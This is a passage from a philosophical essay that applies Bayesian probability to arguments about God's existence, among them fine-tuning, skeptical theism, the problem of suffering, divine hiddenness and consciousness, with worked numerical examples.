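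The creed example may also be persuasive partly because the creed is a message. Text that humans can read is much more probable if some mind wants to address them, whatever else that mind is like. Powerful aliens playing a prank could want that too, so a creed written in the stars would support "some mind wrote this" more strongly than omni-theism. Fine-tuned constants contain no text, so we need other reasons to think that a God would want what they make possible.

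### From the value of life to a likelihood

Barnes argues that if a designer might have any of n reasons for making a universe, and one of them is to bring about intelligent life, then the probability of a life-permitting universe is at least 1/n. Donahue objects that n has no limit, since a designer might want black holes, or exactly three electrons, or a universe that just misses being fit for life. The philosopher Philip Goff gives a similar example. If some other strength of the strong nuclear force would give a universe exactly 10⁸⁰ neutrons, that strength is "fine-tuned" for 10⁸⁰ neutrons. Unless we have grounds for thinking some aims likelier than others, we have no more reason to expect a designer to aim at life than at any of these alternatives.

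Donahue finds those grounds in value, adapting an argument of Rota's:

1. If we can see a powerful reason for a designer to want life, and no comparable reason for other aims, we should give a life-permitting universe a probability that is not negligible.
2. If life is objectively valuable, there is such a reason.
3. Life is objectively valuable, and we can see no comparable reason for wanting three electrons.

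Many people doubt that anything is objectively valuable, but Donahue replies that the argument only requires them to give some credence to the idea that some things are. If they put it at one in a billion, and think a designer would have a one-in-a-billion chance of making life if it were true, the product is one in 10¹⁸. That is still far above the probability that defenders of fine-tuning assign to a life-permitting universe on naturalism.

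The objection that a designer might not care about value at all is harder to answer. Donahue asks us to imagine finding the first thousand digits of pi in the faint radiation left over from the early universe. He says we would infer a mind because pi is objectively significant, without worrying that the mind might be indifferent to mathematics. He admits that it is hard to say exactly where the objection goes wrong. But the digits of pi, like the creed, look like a signal, so our confidence may come from what we know about signalling rather than from any general link between value and what minds want. Minimal theism still leaves open whether a God who knows what is good would also want it.

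Omni-theism closes that gap by including goodness in the hypothesis, which lowers its prior. Manson objects to this version too. He argues that if God is infinitely valuable, God has no reason to create, because infinity plus the finite value of creatures is still infinity. Donahue answers that God might create people for their sake, not to raise the total value. He compares this to a generous act that nobody is obliged to perform, which also explains how God could have a reason to create and still be free not to. But this weakens the prediction, because if creating is optional, God's goodness makes it more likely by an unknown amount.

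Manson also points out that theists believe in at least one mind without a body, so God could have made persons without making a physical universe. Neil Sinhababu says God could have chosen laws that let two electrons fall in love. Donahue concedes that we cannot say how likely God would be to prefer bodies, but denies that this matters. If police find the defendant's fingerprint on a gun, no one can say how probable a print was at that exact spot, but the jury can ignore the spot because it is no more probable if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. Donahue proposes to treat the laws linking minds to bodies likewise, as background that neither hypothesis favours.

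Moving a fact into the background works for the exact form of the laws, but less well for the general fact that the minds we know depend on bodies. If naturalism is true, any minds must depend on physical things, but a God could have made minds without bodies. Someone who thinks there is a 0.3 chance that God would give his creatures bodies should multiply the odds of theism against naturalism by 0.3, rather than treat the fact as background.

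### Skeptical theism

Many theists use the same kind of doubt to respond to the problem of suffering. Skeptical theists hold that humans are too limited to judge what reasons God might have for allowing suffering, so our failure to see a reason is little evidence that there is none. The philosopher Stephen Wykstra supports this with the principle that not seeing something counts against its existence only if we would expect to see it if it were there. If you glance around a kitchen and see neither a horse nor fleas, you have good evidence that there is no horse but poor evidence that there are no fleas. If God's reasons would be beyond our understanding, we should not expect to see them.

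The point that God may have reasons we cannot see is a good reply to someone who argues that there is probably no reason for a fawn's slow death in a forest fire (William Rowe's standard example) because we see none. A Bayesian critic doesn't need that inference. She claims only that suffering of the kind we observe is less probable if God exists than if he does not. To block this claim, skeptical theists such as Michael Bergmann and Peter van Inwagen go further and say that we cannot judge how probable such suffering is if God exists. Its likelihood is then inscrutable, meaning we can say only that it lies between 0 and 1.

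Climenhaga, in *If We Can’t Tell What Theism Predicts*, works out what follows. Recall his illustration, in which likelihoods of 1/1000 with God and 1/10 without cut the credence in theism from 9/10 to 9/109, or about 0.08. Now suppose the 1/1000 is unknown. The highest it could be is 1, which gives

(9/10 × 1) / (9/10 × 1 + 1/10 × 1/10) = 90/91, or about 0.989.

The lowest it could be is 0, which would make theism's probability 0 too. The skeptical theist no longer has to accept 0.08, but can say only that theism's probability lies somewhere between 0 and 0.989.

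Later evidence does not change the odds at the lower end. Suppose religious experience is a thousand times as probable if God exists as if he does not. The odds on theism then rise from 90 to 1 to 90,000 to 1 at the upper end, but stay at 0 at the lower end. Some philosophers think Alvin Plantinga has shown that God and evil are logically compatible, and that the likelihood therefore cannot be exactly 0. But it could still be one in a trillion or less. At one in a trillion, the odds would be about nine in a hundred million even after the evidence of religious experience.

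Climenhaga allows that we can sometimes know a probability without knowing the quantities that make it up. We can know that a fair coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads without knowing the chance that it lands heads and that 53 of the next 100 tosses do too. But when we reason from an effect back to its cause, we need the likelihoods. If someone draws a white ball from one of two urns, we can't say which urn it probably came from unless we know something about how many white balls each contains. God, if he exists, is part of the explanation of the world, so we also need the likelihoods to reason from the world to the probability that he exists.

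An unknown likelihood does not always cause this problem. I may have no idea how probable it is that I would tie my left shoe first this morning, but I can see that God's existence makes no difference to that probability. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and my credence in God stays the same. A theist who could show that the ratio for suffering is also 1 would have an answer to the Bayesian critic. Extreme skeptical theists cannot give this answer, because they claim to be unable to compare the two likelihoods at all.

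A theist might say instead that there is no probability that God would allow suffering, because God is free to allow it or not. The philosopher Mark Murphy holds a view of this kind. Climenhaga replies that theism would then have no probability on our evidence either, so we still could not call it probable. He adds a case similar to one from Hawthorne and Isaacs. If a person who accepts total doubt about evil saw the stars spell out the creed, her evidence would still include the world's suffering, so she could not say that God probably exists. Most people would take this as a reason to reject total doubt.

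Climenhaga infers that a person in this position should be agnostic, because a reasonable belief has to respond to how well the evidence supports it. This part of his case is easier to resist, since philosophers disagree about what makes a belief reasonable. One could say that a person may believe whatever might, for all she knows, be highly probable. But an atheist could use the same rule, and it would be hard to limit what else it permits. Climenhaga gives the example of a meteorite that will wipe out most of humanity tomorrow. If we can't tell how probable such great evils are given God, the meteorite might, for all we know, be at least as probable as theism, and the rule would permit us to believe that it is coming.

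He suggests that skeptical theists claim, more modestly, that our ignorance should make suffering less surprising on theism than it first appears. As another illustration, suppose a person gives 0.8 to the view that the evils have a probability of 1/1000 if God exists, and 0.2 to the view that God has reasons beyond our understanding that raise it to 1/10. Her likelihood is the weighted average, 0.0208, and her credence in God falls from 0.9 to about 0.65. Suffering still counts against God, but much less than it did when the credence fell to 0.08. Perrine and Wykstra, in *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*, also prefer a moderate form of skeptical theism, and hope it will let believers gradually discern some of God's purposes.

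### Retreating to single evils

Simek (2025), in *The Limits of Skeptical Theism*, argues that skeptical theists cannot admit that we can judge the likelihood of the world's suffering as a whole while keeping total doubt about single cases such as Rowe's fawn. He accepts Climenhaga's result and calls this combination the most promising response left, but argues that it fails because of how the probabilities combine. The probability of all the evils together, given God, is the product of the probability of one evil, the probability of another given that one, and so on. If we know nothing about any of the factors, we know nothing useful about the product.

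One objection draws on the paradox of the preface. An author may believe each claim in her book and still be confident that the book contains a mistake, so perhaps we can judge a collection without judging its members. Simek replies that the author has separate evidence, the mistakes in her earlier books. The theist would likewise need a separate reason to expect a world with this much suffering. Giving one would be theodicy, the attempt to explain why God would allow evil, and skeptical theists would find it hard to do this because they doubt our ability to weigh God's reasons.

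Callahan's *What to Expect from the God of History* (2022) gives reasons to think the retreat has things nearly backwards. In her example, Meredith learns that her sister Isabel has been the victim of a violent crime, and knows that this happens to 20 per cent of people like Isabel. Unless Meredith has reason to think Isabel was specially protected, she should put the probability of the crime at about 0.2 whether or not God exists, because a loving God, if he exists, has already allowed the crimes behind the statistic. The crime is terrible, and Meredith may reasonably be shaken, but it is not further evidence against God.

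Callahan doesn't extend this to the whole record of evil, which may still be strong evidence. But her example suggests that many of the later factors in Simek's product are known. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are three evils in history, and that the second and third each have a probability of 0.2 given the earlier ones, with or without God, so their factors cancel. If the first evil has a probability of 0.5 without God and an unknown probability with God, the Bayes factor for all three together lies anywhere between 0 and 2. Simek is therefore right that doubt about single evils carries over to the whole record, since one unknown factor makes the total unknown. But we can estimate the factors for routine evils, and the harder question is why the record is like this in the first place.

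### Applying the same doubt to both sides

Theists apply a double standard if they argue that God would want conscious creatures but say that nobody can guess whether he would prevent suffering. Atheists do the same if they claim to know what God would want when the evidence is a famine, but not when it is a life-permitting universe. A working rule is to apply the same standard of doubt to favourable and unfavourable evidence.

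Breaking the rule can produce almost any answer. Suppose a person starts with a credence of 0.5 that God exists, and that conscious creatures have a probability of 0.5 if God exists and 0.01 if he does not. Given such creatures, suffering has a probability of 0.01 if God exists and 0.5 if he does not. These figures are illustrations, chosen so that the two facts balance.

| Treatment of the evidence | Factor for creatures | Factor for suffering | Credence in God |
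|---|---|---|---|
| Both counted in full | 50 | 1/50 | 0.50 |
| Suffering left out as unknowable | 50 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Creatures left out as unknowable | 1 | 1/50 | 0.02 |
| Suffering discounted tenfold | 50 | 1/5 | 0.91 |
| Both discounted tenfold | 5 | 1/5 | 0.50 |
| Both likelihoods on God unknown | 0 to 100 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 0.995 |

The believer at 0.98 and the atheist at 0.02 agree on every number they both use. They reach different results because each leaves out the number that counts against their own view, calling it unknowable. Leaving a fact out gives it a factor of 1, so it isn't a neutral response to ignorance. Someone who doesn't know the number has to accept the wide range in the last row.

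A theist can apply the same standard to every fact and still reach different verdicts. She may argue that it takes less knowledge to see that conscious creatures are good than to judge whether a particular famine prevents something worse, because nobody can trace the famine's consequences. This distinction is fair if she applies it everywhere. When a patient recovers after prayer, nobody can trace the consequences of that either, so she can't confidently count the recovery as something God would want.

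Donahue's answer to a related objection shows how easily the standards can diverge. The objection is that if the suffering in our universe outweighs the good, a good designer would have had reason not to make it. Donahue replies that, for all we know, it doesn't. But it still might, and the likelihood must reflect that chance. He could treat the existence of life and the suffering in it as separate facts and count only the first at this stage, but then he must count the suffering later.

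A person can test her consistency by imagining the opposite evidence. If she would have taken a world with conscious creatures and no suffering as evidence for God, then she already has a view about what God would do, and by conservation of expected evidence, the suffering she finds must lower her credence in God. Similarly, if an atheist thinks a bodiless observer who found a lifeless universe would have had evidence against a good creator, then he must count finding life as evidence for one.

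## Weighing suffering, divine hiddenness and consciousness

Creatures suffer, many of them don't believe in God, and they are conscious. These facts overlap, since only a conscious creature can be in pain. Someone who counts consciousness as evidence must therefore judge how probable pain is given that there are conscious creatures, or she will count the improbability of minds twice. Anderson and Russell (2021), in *Divine Hiddenness and Other Evidence*, note that the order in which she counts the facts doesn't change the answer. The figures for suffering below assume that conscious creatures exist, although this section discusses consciousness last.

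### Draper's argument from pain and pleasure

Draper's 1989 argument compares theism with the hypothesis of indifference, on which no benevolent or malevolent non-human person is responsible for how creatures fare. The strategy comes from Hume, whose character Philo considers whether the first causes of the universe are perfectly good, perfectly malicious, a mixture, or neither. He thinks the mix of good and ill in life makes the first two unlikely, and the steadiness of nature's laws makes a battle between good and bad powers unlikely, which leaves indifference. Howard-Snyder (1994), in *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role of Pain and Pleasure*, points out that this approach has the advantage of counting good and ill together, so a theist can't reply that the good in the world makes up for the evil.

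Draper uses "pain" for all physical and emotional suffering, and "pleasure" just as broadly. He calls a pain or pleasure biologically useful if it contributes to a creature's survival or reproduction, and not by accident. The pain that makes a child pull her hand off a stove is useful. Some useless pain comes from a body that has stopped working properly, as in terminal cancer, and some is of a kind that usually helps but can't in the circumstances, such as the pain of burning to death. Draper thinks nearly all biologically useless pain and pleasure fits one of these descriptions.

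He then compares likelihoods for three facts, taking each as known before he turns to the next:

1. **Humans feel biologically useful pain and pleasure.** Other parts of organisms serve survival, and on indifference we have no reason to expect pain to be an exception. On theism we do, because pain is bad in itself and an all-powerful God could make bodies that work without it.
2. **Other animals do too.** If God lets humans suffer because suffering plays some part in their moral lives, that reason does not apply to creatures that make no moral choices.
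3. **Much pain and pleasure is useless, and it looks like a by-product of the useful kind.** Many creatures suffer intensely, many more are far from happy, and we find little connection between useless pain and justice or virtue.

Draper claims that the facts about humans and about useless pain are much more probable on indifference, and the fact about animals somewhat more probable. To illustrate with invented numbers:

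| Fact | Likelihood on indifference | Likelihood on theism | Factor for indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful pain and pleasure in humans | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Useful pain and pleasure in other animals | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| The pattern of useless pain and pleasure | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| All three | 0.2 | 0.004 | 50 |

Howard-Snyder disputes every row. The indifference hypothesis alone gives us no reason to expect pain to be useful. We expect this because we know that other parts of organisms are useful, and theists know that as well. Draper therefore needs a reason to expect an exception on theism. He offers this one: for all we know, God's reasons for allowing pain rule out its being useful. Howard-Snyder thinks this justifies a slight difference at most. If 51 of your 100 students are women, and all you know is that a student called Pat is coming to see you, you have hardly any more reason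 to expect a woman than a man. He adds that pain might have both a moral and a biological purpose, and that if God has fewer reasons to allow animal pain, we should expect less of it rather than none at all.

These replies weaken Draper's case more for useful pain than for useless pain. A morally perfect God has a reason to avoid any pain that isn't needed for some good, so on theism we should give some probability to worlds where pain stops once a creature can do nothing about it. On indifference, nobody would arrange that. In our world, a person trapped in a fire goes on hurting. Someone who accepts Howard-Snyder's replies about useful pain, but not about useless pain, would set the factors in the first two rows to 1, and the evidence would then favour indifference by a factor of 5 instead of 50.

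### What a theodicy adds and what it costs

A theodicy can be treated in this calculation as an attempt to raise the likelihood of suffering on theism. That likelihood is then a weighted average over two cases, one in which the theist's story about God's reasons is true and one in which it is false. Suppose that the facts in the table have a likelihood of 0.05 if the story is true and 0.004 if God exists but the story is false. If the story has a probability of 0.3 given theism, the likelihood on theism is (0.3 × 0.05) + (0.7 × 0.004), or about 0.018, and the factor for indifference falls from 50 to about 11. A story can never add more to this likelihood than its own probability given theism. One that made the facts certain but had a probability of only 0.01 would lower the factor to about 14, so it would help less than the more probable story, even though it fits the facts better.

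The free will reply is that God gives people the power to choose between good and evil, and some choose evil. This requires libertarian freedom, meaning that earlier causes do not settle our choices. Draper, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sees little reason to believe that we have such freedom unless one starts by assuming omni-theism. The reply also covers only the harm that people do, so it doesn't explain why deer starve. Draper adds that many people live in conditions that push them towards wrongdoing or leave them little freedom, and that God could easily have avoided these conditions. Such conditions are surprising if God values freedom enough to allow murder.

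Stable laws could account for more of the facts, because hunger, disease and fire all follow from them. Howard-Snyder, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Atheism*, lists goods that seem to need regular laws, including effective choice, loving relationships and the satisfaction of scientific enquiry. He adds, following Leibniz, that a universe that never needed adjusting would itself be a great good, because it would display its maker's wisdom and power. He is writing about whether God would intervene to create species, but theists can use the same goods to explain suffering. Draper had dismissed a similar idea by comparing the universe to a car. We would like a car that never needed refuelling because it would save us time and effort, but an all-powerful being has no need to save either.

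A theist who uses this reply against Draper has to add that God could not have chosen laws that produced the same goods with much less pain, and that he values regularity more than preventing the worst suffering. The second claim is hard to believe of a morally perfect being, since a few unnoticed exceptions, such as a tumour that stops growing, would not prevent anyone from making choices or doing science.

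John Hick favoured the soul-making reply, on which people need danger and loss to develop virtues such as courage and compassion. It fits some lives well, but it doesn't explain the suffering of animals or of infants who die, and many people are broken by what they suffer. Theists often add a life after death in which people can complete their development. This addition lowers the prior probability of their hypothesis less than it might seem to, because a God who loves people has a reason not to let them perish, and Howard-Snyder notes that we have no reason to expect God to give us happiness in this life rather than later. An afterlife could make up for suffering, but that wouldn't explain why the suffering had to come first.

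None of these stories covers all the facts, so a theist may need several, and the probability that all of them are true is no higher than that of the least probable one. She can also accept that suffering counts against God and argue that other evidence outweighs it. Alvin Plantinga, for example, thinks a theist can grant Draper's comparison and still reasonably believe in God because of religious experience. Silver (2002) argues that this defence fails.

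### A creator who cares more about beauty

The appeal to stable laws may help a different creator more. Draper observes that elegant laws and the long history of evolution have aesthetic value. A morally perfect God, he argues, would not accept horrific suffering as the price of such goods. The creator in aesthetic deism, who puts beauty and interest before the welfare of creatures, would. This leads to what Draper calls the decisive evidence argument:

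1. Aesthetic deism is at least as intrinsically probable as omni-theism.
2. Apart from the facts about good and evil, the evidence does not favour omni-theism over aesthetic deism.
3. The facts about good and evil strongly favour aesthetic deism.

Aesthetic deism is therefore many times more probable than omni-theism, which makes omni-theism very probably false. If the two have equal priors and the facts about good and evil favour aesthetic deism by 20 to 1, the credence in omni-theism is at most 1/21, or about 0.05.

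The second premise is hard to attack, because this creator would want much the same kind of world as a good God, apart from the suffering. Libertarian free will might be an exception if we have it, but Draper replies that a story with real surprises is better than a predictable one, or that the characters may only need to think they are free. For the third premise, he points out that good stories need struggle and a mixture of benefit and harm. He also cites the Book of Job, where a righteous man accuses God of injustice and God responds by describing the grandeur of the cosmos and the animals without addressing the charge.

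However, we have little idea how much suffering an all-powerful playwright would want. Animals were in pain for hundreds of millions of years before humans existed, and it is not obvious that this makes for good drama. Anyone who doubts that we can judge a good God's reasons should have similar doubts about judging this creator's taste, so a factor of 20 may be too large.

Swinburne objects to the first premise. He argues that aesthetic deism has to posit a bad desire to explain why the creator doesn't do what is best, while omni-theism doesn't, because an all-knowing being will do what is best unless something interferes. Draper replies, as he did to Swinburne's derivation of God's goodness, that a being could know what is good without wanting to do it.

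The earlier example of a person unsure about Swinburne's view of motivation shows how much this matters. She gave that view a credence of 0.5, and gave a limitless mind a 0.55 probability of being morally perfect. Suppose she also thinks that such a mind has a 0.1 probability of caring most about beauty if Swinburne is wrong, and almost none if he is right. Her overall probability that it cares most about beauty is then about 0.05, so omni-theism starts eleven times as probable as aesthetic deism. Evidence favoring aesthetic deism by 20 to 1 makes it less than twice as probable as omni-theism, and the upper limit on the probability of omni-theism rises from 0.05 to about 0.35. To conclude that omni-theism is very probably false, she would have to be more confident that Swinburne is wrong, or find stronger evidence.

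### Divine hiddenness

J. L. Schellenberg's argument concerns people who don't believe in God but have not shut him out. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* sets out the latest version, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If God exists, he perfectly loves every person there is.
2. If he perfectly loves them, he is always open to a relationship with anyone capable of one.
3. A person can't knowingly relate to someone she doesn't believe exists, and she can't choose to believe just by trying. If God is always open, therefore, every capable person believes in him unless she resists.
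4. Some capable people do not believe and do not resist.
5. So God does not exist.

Schellenberg uses "resistance" to mean something like wanting to live without God and then avoiding evidence or investigating carelessly. He thinks many non-believers are not resistant in this sense, including honest seekers who end up as agnostics, former believers who long to regain their faith, and whole societies with no idea of a personal God, such as prehistoric hunter-gatherers.

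Schellenberg thinks the links between God, love and openness are necessary truths, so he would put the probability of non-resistant non-belief at 0 if God exists. Someone who is unsure about those links should use a higher figure. Suppose she gives them a credence of 0.6 and thinks that if they fail, non-resistant non-belief has a probability of 0.5 given God. Its overall probability given God is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Its probability given naturalism is close to 1, so it favours naturalism by about 5 to 1. This evidence is much weaker than a disproof, but using it does not require certainty about Schellenberg's premises.

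Other philosophers argue directly from likelihoods. Stephen Maitzen points out that almost everyone believes in a personal God in some countries and few people do in others. Jason Marsh points out that early humans' natural ways of thinking led them to limited spirits rather than to one supreme God. Both argue that naturalism explains these facts better than theism does.

In The Catholic Herald's *The problem of divine hiddenness* (August 2026), Clement Harrold replies with a test much like the one Wykstra applied to suffering, but adds that we must have searched properly for the missing evidence. He thinks our limited perspective makes it hard for us to say how obvious God ought to be. The test is reasonable, but total doubt about this would make the likelihood of hiddenness given theism inscrutable, not equal to its likelihood given naturalism. Harrold also needs to weaken Schellenberg's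 reason for expecting more evidence, which is that a loving God would want a relationship.

Swinburne suggests that God permits some non-belief, as well as some suffering, because he gives people deep responsibility for one another. This might raise the probability of non-belief given theism where believers have failed to share what they know with their neighbours. It can't do much to explain non-belief in societies that had no contact with believers.

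Some philosophers think hiddenness adds nothing once we have counted evil. Jonathan Kvanvig, for example, argues that it is only a special case of the problem of evil. Anderson and Russell reply that inhabited exoplanets are a special case of exoplanets, but someone who knows that exoplanets exist would still learn a great deal from hearing that one is inhabited. Similarly, someone who knows all about pain could still be surprised to learn how many sincere seekers never find God.

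However, we have to judge hiddenness with suffering already taken into account, and it isn't obvious whether this makes hiddenness stronger or weaker evidence. Travis Dumsday argues that if God has a reason to allow evil, that may also give him a reason to allow something that undermines belief in him. Non-belief then becomes less surprising. But if God lets people suffer for reasons they can't understand, we might expect him at least to assure them that there is a reason. Many who suffer have no such assurance, which makes hiddenness more surprising.

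Theists may also say that hiddenness fits a narrower conception of God, such as a God so far above us that we shouldn't expect to notice him. Suppose we give a credence of 0.1 to this remote God, 0.4 to other conceptions of God, and 0.5 to naturalism. Suppose also that hiddenness has a probability of 1 on naturalism and on the remote God, and 0.1 on the other conceptions. Updating on hiddenness raises the credence in the remote God from 0.1 to about 0.16, but lowers the credence in theism as a whole from 0.5 to about 0.22. The evidence therefore supports one kind of God while counting against God's existence overall. *Divine Hiddenness and Evidence for God* (Anderson 2025) takes the Bayesian approach further. A theist can accept this approach and agree that God's hiddenness is surprising without having to become an atheist.

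### Consciousness

Theists have a good case that consciousness favours their view, since a God who wants to love creatures and be loved by them would need conscious creatures. Page's *Arguing to Theism from Consciousness* puts this in Bayesian form. He assumes for simplicity that theism and naturalism are the only options, and gives each a prior of 0.5. He then gives consciousness (other than God's own) a probability of 0.75 on theism and 0.5 on naturalism, which raises the probability of theism only to 0.6. He sets the likelihood on theism below 1 partly because a perfectly good God might create nothing, and the likelihood on naturalism as high as 0.5 because, for all we know, many possible godless worlds have laws that produce minds easily.

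Page thinks this version is hard to assess, so he offers another that takes our laws of nature as known. In this version, if God exists, he has created something, and godless worlds with more helpful laws no longer count. Page assumes that the laws themselves favour neither side. He gives consciousness a high probability on theism and a low one on naturalism. He draws these probabilities as sections of a bar instead of giving figures because he thinks we can only estimate them roughly. With illustrative values of 0.8 and 0.1, the Bayes factor is 8, and the probability of theism rises from 0.5 to about 0.89.

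He argues for the low figure on each account of consciousness. If materialism is true and conscious states are physical states, matter has to be organised in a very specific way to produce them. Evolution favours creatures that find food and escape predators, and Page thinks computation without feeling would do that just as well. He says nobody would worry about causing pain by running 100 billion random computer programs, so we must think very few simple programs are conscious. Evolution on earth has produced only about five billion species, far fewer than 100 billion. If dualism is true and conscious states are something beyond physical states, they still seem to arise only from highly complex systems. If panpsychism is true, everything has some conscious aspect, so consciousness is certain, but Page thinks matter of that kind is more to be expected if God chose it.

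The comparison with random programs is weak because species are not independent random draws. They descend from common ancestors, and natural selection favours nervous systems that combine information from the senses, remember and learn. If consciousness comes with that sort of processing, it may be quite probable once animals with brains evolve. Page replies that we have no reason, apart from the fact that we are conscious, to think that the computations evolution favours are the conscious ones. That is fair, but we also have no reason to think they are not, so the likelihood on naturalism should be an average over theories that make it high and theories that make it tiny. Even a 0.2 credence that brains like ours are bound to be conscious would keep the average from falling far below 0.2, provided that our laws made such brains likely to evolve.

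Page also considers the objection that our laws and the universe's initial conditions together may have made consciousness certain. He answers that the right initial conditions are very improbable on naturalism. A reasoner who accepts this answer must not count those conditions again when she considers fine-tuning.

### The fallacy of understated evidence

Draper points out that our conscious states, personalities and even the apparent unity of the self depend very heavily on what happens in our brains. Given that conscious creatures exist, source physicalism leads us to expect this dependence. Theism gives us much less reason to expect it, because on theism at least one mind, God's, doesn't depend on anything physical. Citing the existence of consciousness as evidence for theism while leaving out this dependence commits what Draper calls the fallacy of understated evidence.

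Suppose, again with invented numbers, that given conscious creatures, such close dependence on brains has a probability of 0.9 on naturalism and 0.18 on theism. The factor for theism is then 1/5, which reduces the earlier factor of 8 to 1.6. A person who starts with a credence of 0.5 in theism rises to about 0.89 when she counts consciousness, then falls to about 0.62 when she also counts the dependence of minds on brains.

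Page would answer that however consciousness arises, its existence is more probable on theism, unless the critic can show that God would be unlikely to produce it in that way. A theist might add that creatures need bodies to act in a shared world and to help or harm one another. If for that reason she puts the probability that consciousness depends on brains at 0.6 on theism, the Bayes factor for this dependence is only 2/3, and her credence after both facts is about 0.84. But she can't avoid the second step by assuming some theory of consciousness and comparing likelihoods within it. Page himself asks how probable panpsychism is on each view, and we should ask the same about materialism, which naturalism gives us much more reason to expect.

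Naturalists can understate the evidence too. An atheist who cites the effects of brain damage but says nothing about why there are minds to be affected has left out the factor of 8. Neither side needs to add details indefinitely, because at some point further details are equally probable on both views. For example, nerve cells use sodium to send signals, but this specific fact about conscious creatures gives us no reason to change the odds.

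## Weighing the existence and fine-tuning of the universe

The estimates for suffering and consciousness assumed a universe whose laws allow bodies and brains to evolve. That universe is also part of the evidence, and a reasoner can divide it into two facts, that there is a universe at all and that, given laws like ours, it permits life. Page's second argument from consciousness starts from our laws, so its factor can follow the factors for these two facts in the chain, provided the reasoner counts the early conditions of the universe only once.

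### Why there is a universe at all

Older cosmological arguments, such as those of Aquinas and Leibniz, are meant to prove that the world has a cause or a sufficient reason outside itself. Swinburne makes the weaker claim that a physical universe is very unlikely to exist without a cause, whereas God might well make one. In his view, this holds even if the past is infinite, because explaining each state of the universe by an earlier one would not explain why there is any series of states at all.

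The sample values he offered Gwiazda show how much this argument can raise the credence in God. He assigned 0.01 to God, about 0.98 to there being nothing, and about 0.0055 to there being some world without God. Suppose God would make a universe half the time and otherwise create nothing. Learning that there is a universe then leaves 0.005 for God and 0.0055 for a world without God, so the credence in God rises from 0.01 to 0.005/0.0105, or about 0.48.

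The rise comes almost entirely from the 0.98. Swinburne thinks the most probable state of affairs is that nothing exists, because it is the simplest. But Peter van Inwagen argued in 1996 that there is only one way for there to be nothing and infinitely many ways for there to be something, so if all the ways are equally probable, the probability of nothing is zero and the existence of something is no surprise. We have no way to test either method.

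The effect also depends on what the reasoner takes as known. If she starts by knowing that something exists, as Poston does, her prior for God on these values rises to about 0.64. Learning that there is a universe then lowers her credence to 0.48, because God might have existed alone, whereas the godless alternatives all contain a universe. The universe's existence can therefore count for or against theism, depending on the starting point, although the final credence is the same.

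A similar mistake is to take the prior from one definition of naturalism and the likelihood from another. On these values, "There is no God" has a prior of 0.99 and makes the probability of a universe only 0.0056. "There is a physical universe and no God" has a prior of 0.0055 and makes a universe certain. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.0055 for both definitions. But a naturalist who combines the prior of 0.99 with the likelihood of 1 will put the probability of God at about 0.005, and a theist who combines the prior of 0.0055 with the likelihood of 0.0056 will put it at over 0.99.

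Critics often object that God might not have created anything. Barnes answers that naturalism gives no reason to expect a universe either, so the most a naturalist can show is that the universe's existence favors neither view. Someone whose prior already takes into account that something exists should expect little from this argument, and most of the recent debate concerns fine-tuning.

### One constant in detail

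The equations of physics contain numbers that physicists can measure but cannot calculate. Barnes counts 31 of them in the standard theories of particle physics and cosmology. Physicists call such a number fine-tuned for life if life could exist only for values in a narrow part of its possible range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* points out that the term does not imply anyone tuned the number.

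The cosmological constant, which measures the energy of empty space, is the most striking case. In our universe it is about 10⁻¹²⁰ of the Planck density, a unit built from the gravitational constant, the speed of light and Planck's constant. A positive value pushes space apart and a negative one pulls it together. Barnes reports that if the constant were above 10⁻⁹⁰ in these units, matter would stop clumping after one second, leaving a thin gas of hydrogen and helium. If it were below −10⁻⁹⁰, the universe would collapse within a second. These limits are wide, since 10⁻⁹⁰ is 10³⁰ times the actual value. Nothing complex could form in either case, so the limits do not assume that life must resemble ours.

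Barnes builds his argument on such cases:

1. If evidence is far more probable on one theory than on another, it strongly favours the first.
2. A life-permitting universe is vanishingly improbable on naturalism.
3. It is not vanishingly improbable on theism.
4. So it strongly favours theism over naturalism.

Barnes's main contribution is a calculation for the second premise. Nobody can survey every possible law of nature, so he keeps the equations we have and varies only the constants. The third premise depends on whether God would want life.

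| Constants | What life needs | Possible range | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological constant, in Planck units | Between −10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁰ | −1 to 1 | 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| Square of the Higgs field's strength, which sets particle masses, in Planck units | Below 10⁻³³ | 0 to 1 | 10⁻³³ |
| Three numbers that fix the masses of the up quark, down quark and electron | Below 0.00003, 0.00007 and 0.00004 | Mostly around 1 | 10⁻¹³ |

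He treats the constants as independent and multiplies the probabilities, which gives 1 in 10¹³⁶. He leaves out several other constants, including the neutrino masses, because the physics behind them is unsettled.

Some physicists think the tuning is less extreme than this. Fred Adams argues that the habitable range is quite wide, and that the universe could have been more favorable to life. Barnes agrees that earlier writers overstated some limits on stars, but the table does not rely on those limits.

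A more serious worry is that possible universes with our equations may not be typical of all possible universes. Barnes compares his method to looking for lost keys under the only street lamp. He replies that the sample is biased in the naturalist's favour, because it starts from laws that we know permit life. Physicists have also tried other laws and found none that permits life without some tuning. If gravity were repulsive, for example, matter would not clump, and with electromagnetism but no quantum mechanics, atoms would not be stable.

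Barnes is less convincing about deeper laws that physicists may yet discover. He says that these might make the universe look more finely tuned or less, and that the two possibilities cancel out. They don't, because a likelihood is an average over the possibilities. Suppose the present estimate of some probability is one in a million, and a deeper theory is equally likely to change it to one in a hundred or to one in ten billion. The average is about 0.005, which is 5,000 times the present estimate.

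A deeper law does not by itself help naturalists, because a law with no adjustable numbers might still forbid life. They need some credence that most possible deepest laws permit life. If a reasoner puts that credence at one in a thousand, her likelihood of a life-permitting universe on naturalism is about 0.001, whatever she thinks of the table. She could use 10⁻¹³⁶ only if she gave similarly tiny credence both to that possibility and to a mistake in the argument.

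### Chance or ignorance

Nobody has evidence that our universe was picked at random from a range of possible universes, as a figure like 10⁻¹³⁶ suggests. The physicists Sabine Hossenfelder and James Wells have objected to probabilities of this kind. Wells argues that if the constants are "just so", it makes no sense to call them improbable.

Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, replies that these probabilities describe our ignorance and do not require a random process. Giving a credence of 0.1 to a particular value for an unknown digit of pi doesn't require one either. Fowlie is writing about arguments within particle physics, but the point also applies to arguments about God. The lottery reading would fail anyway, because if physical possibility means whatever the actual laws allow, our constants have a physical probability of 1.

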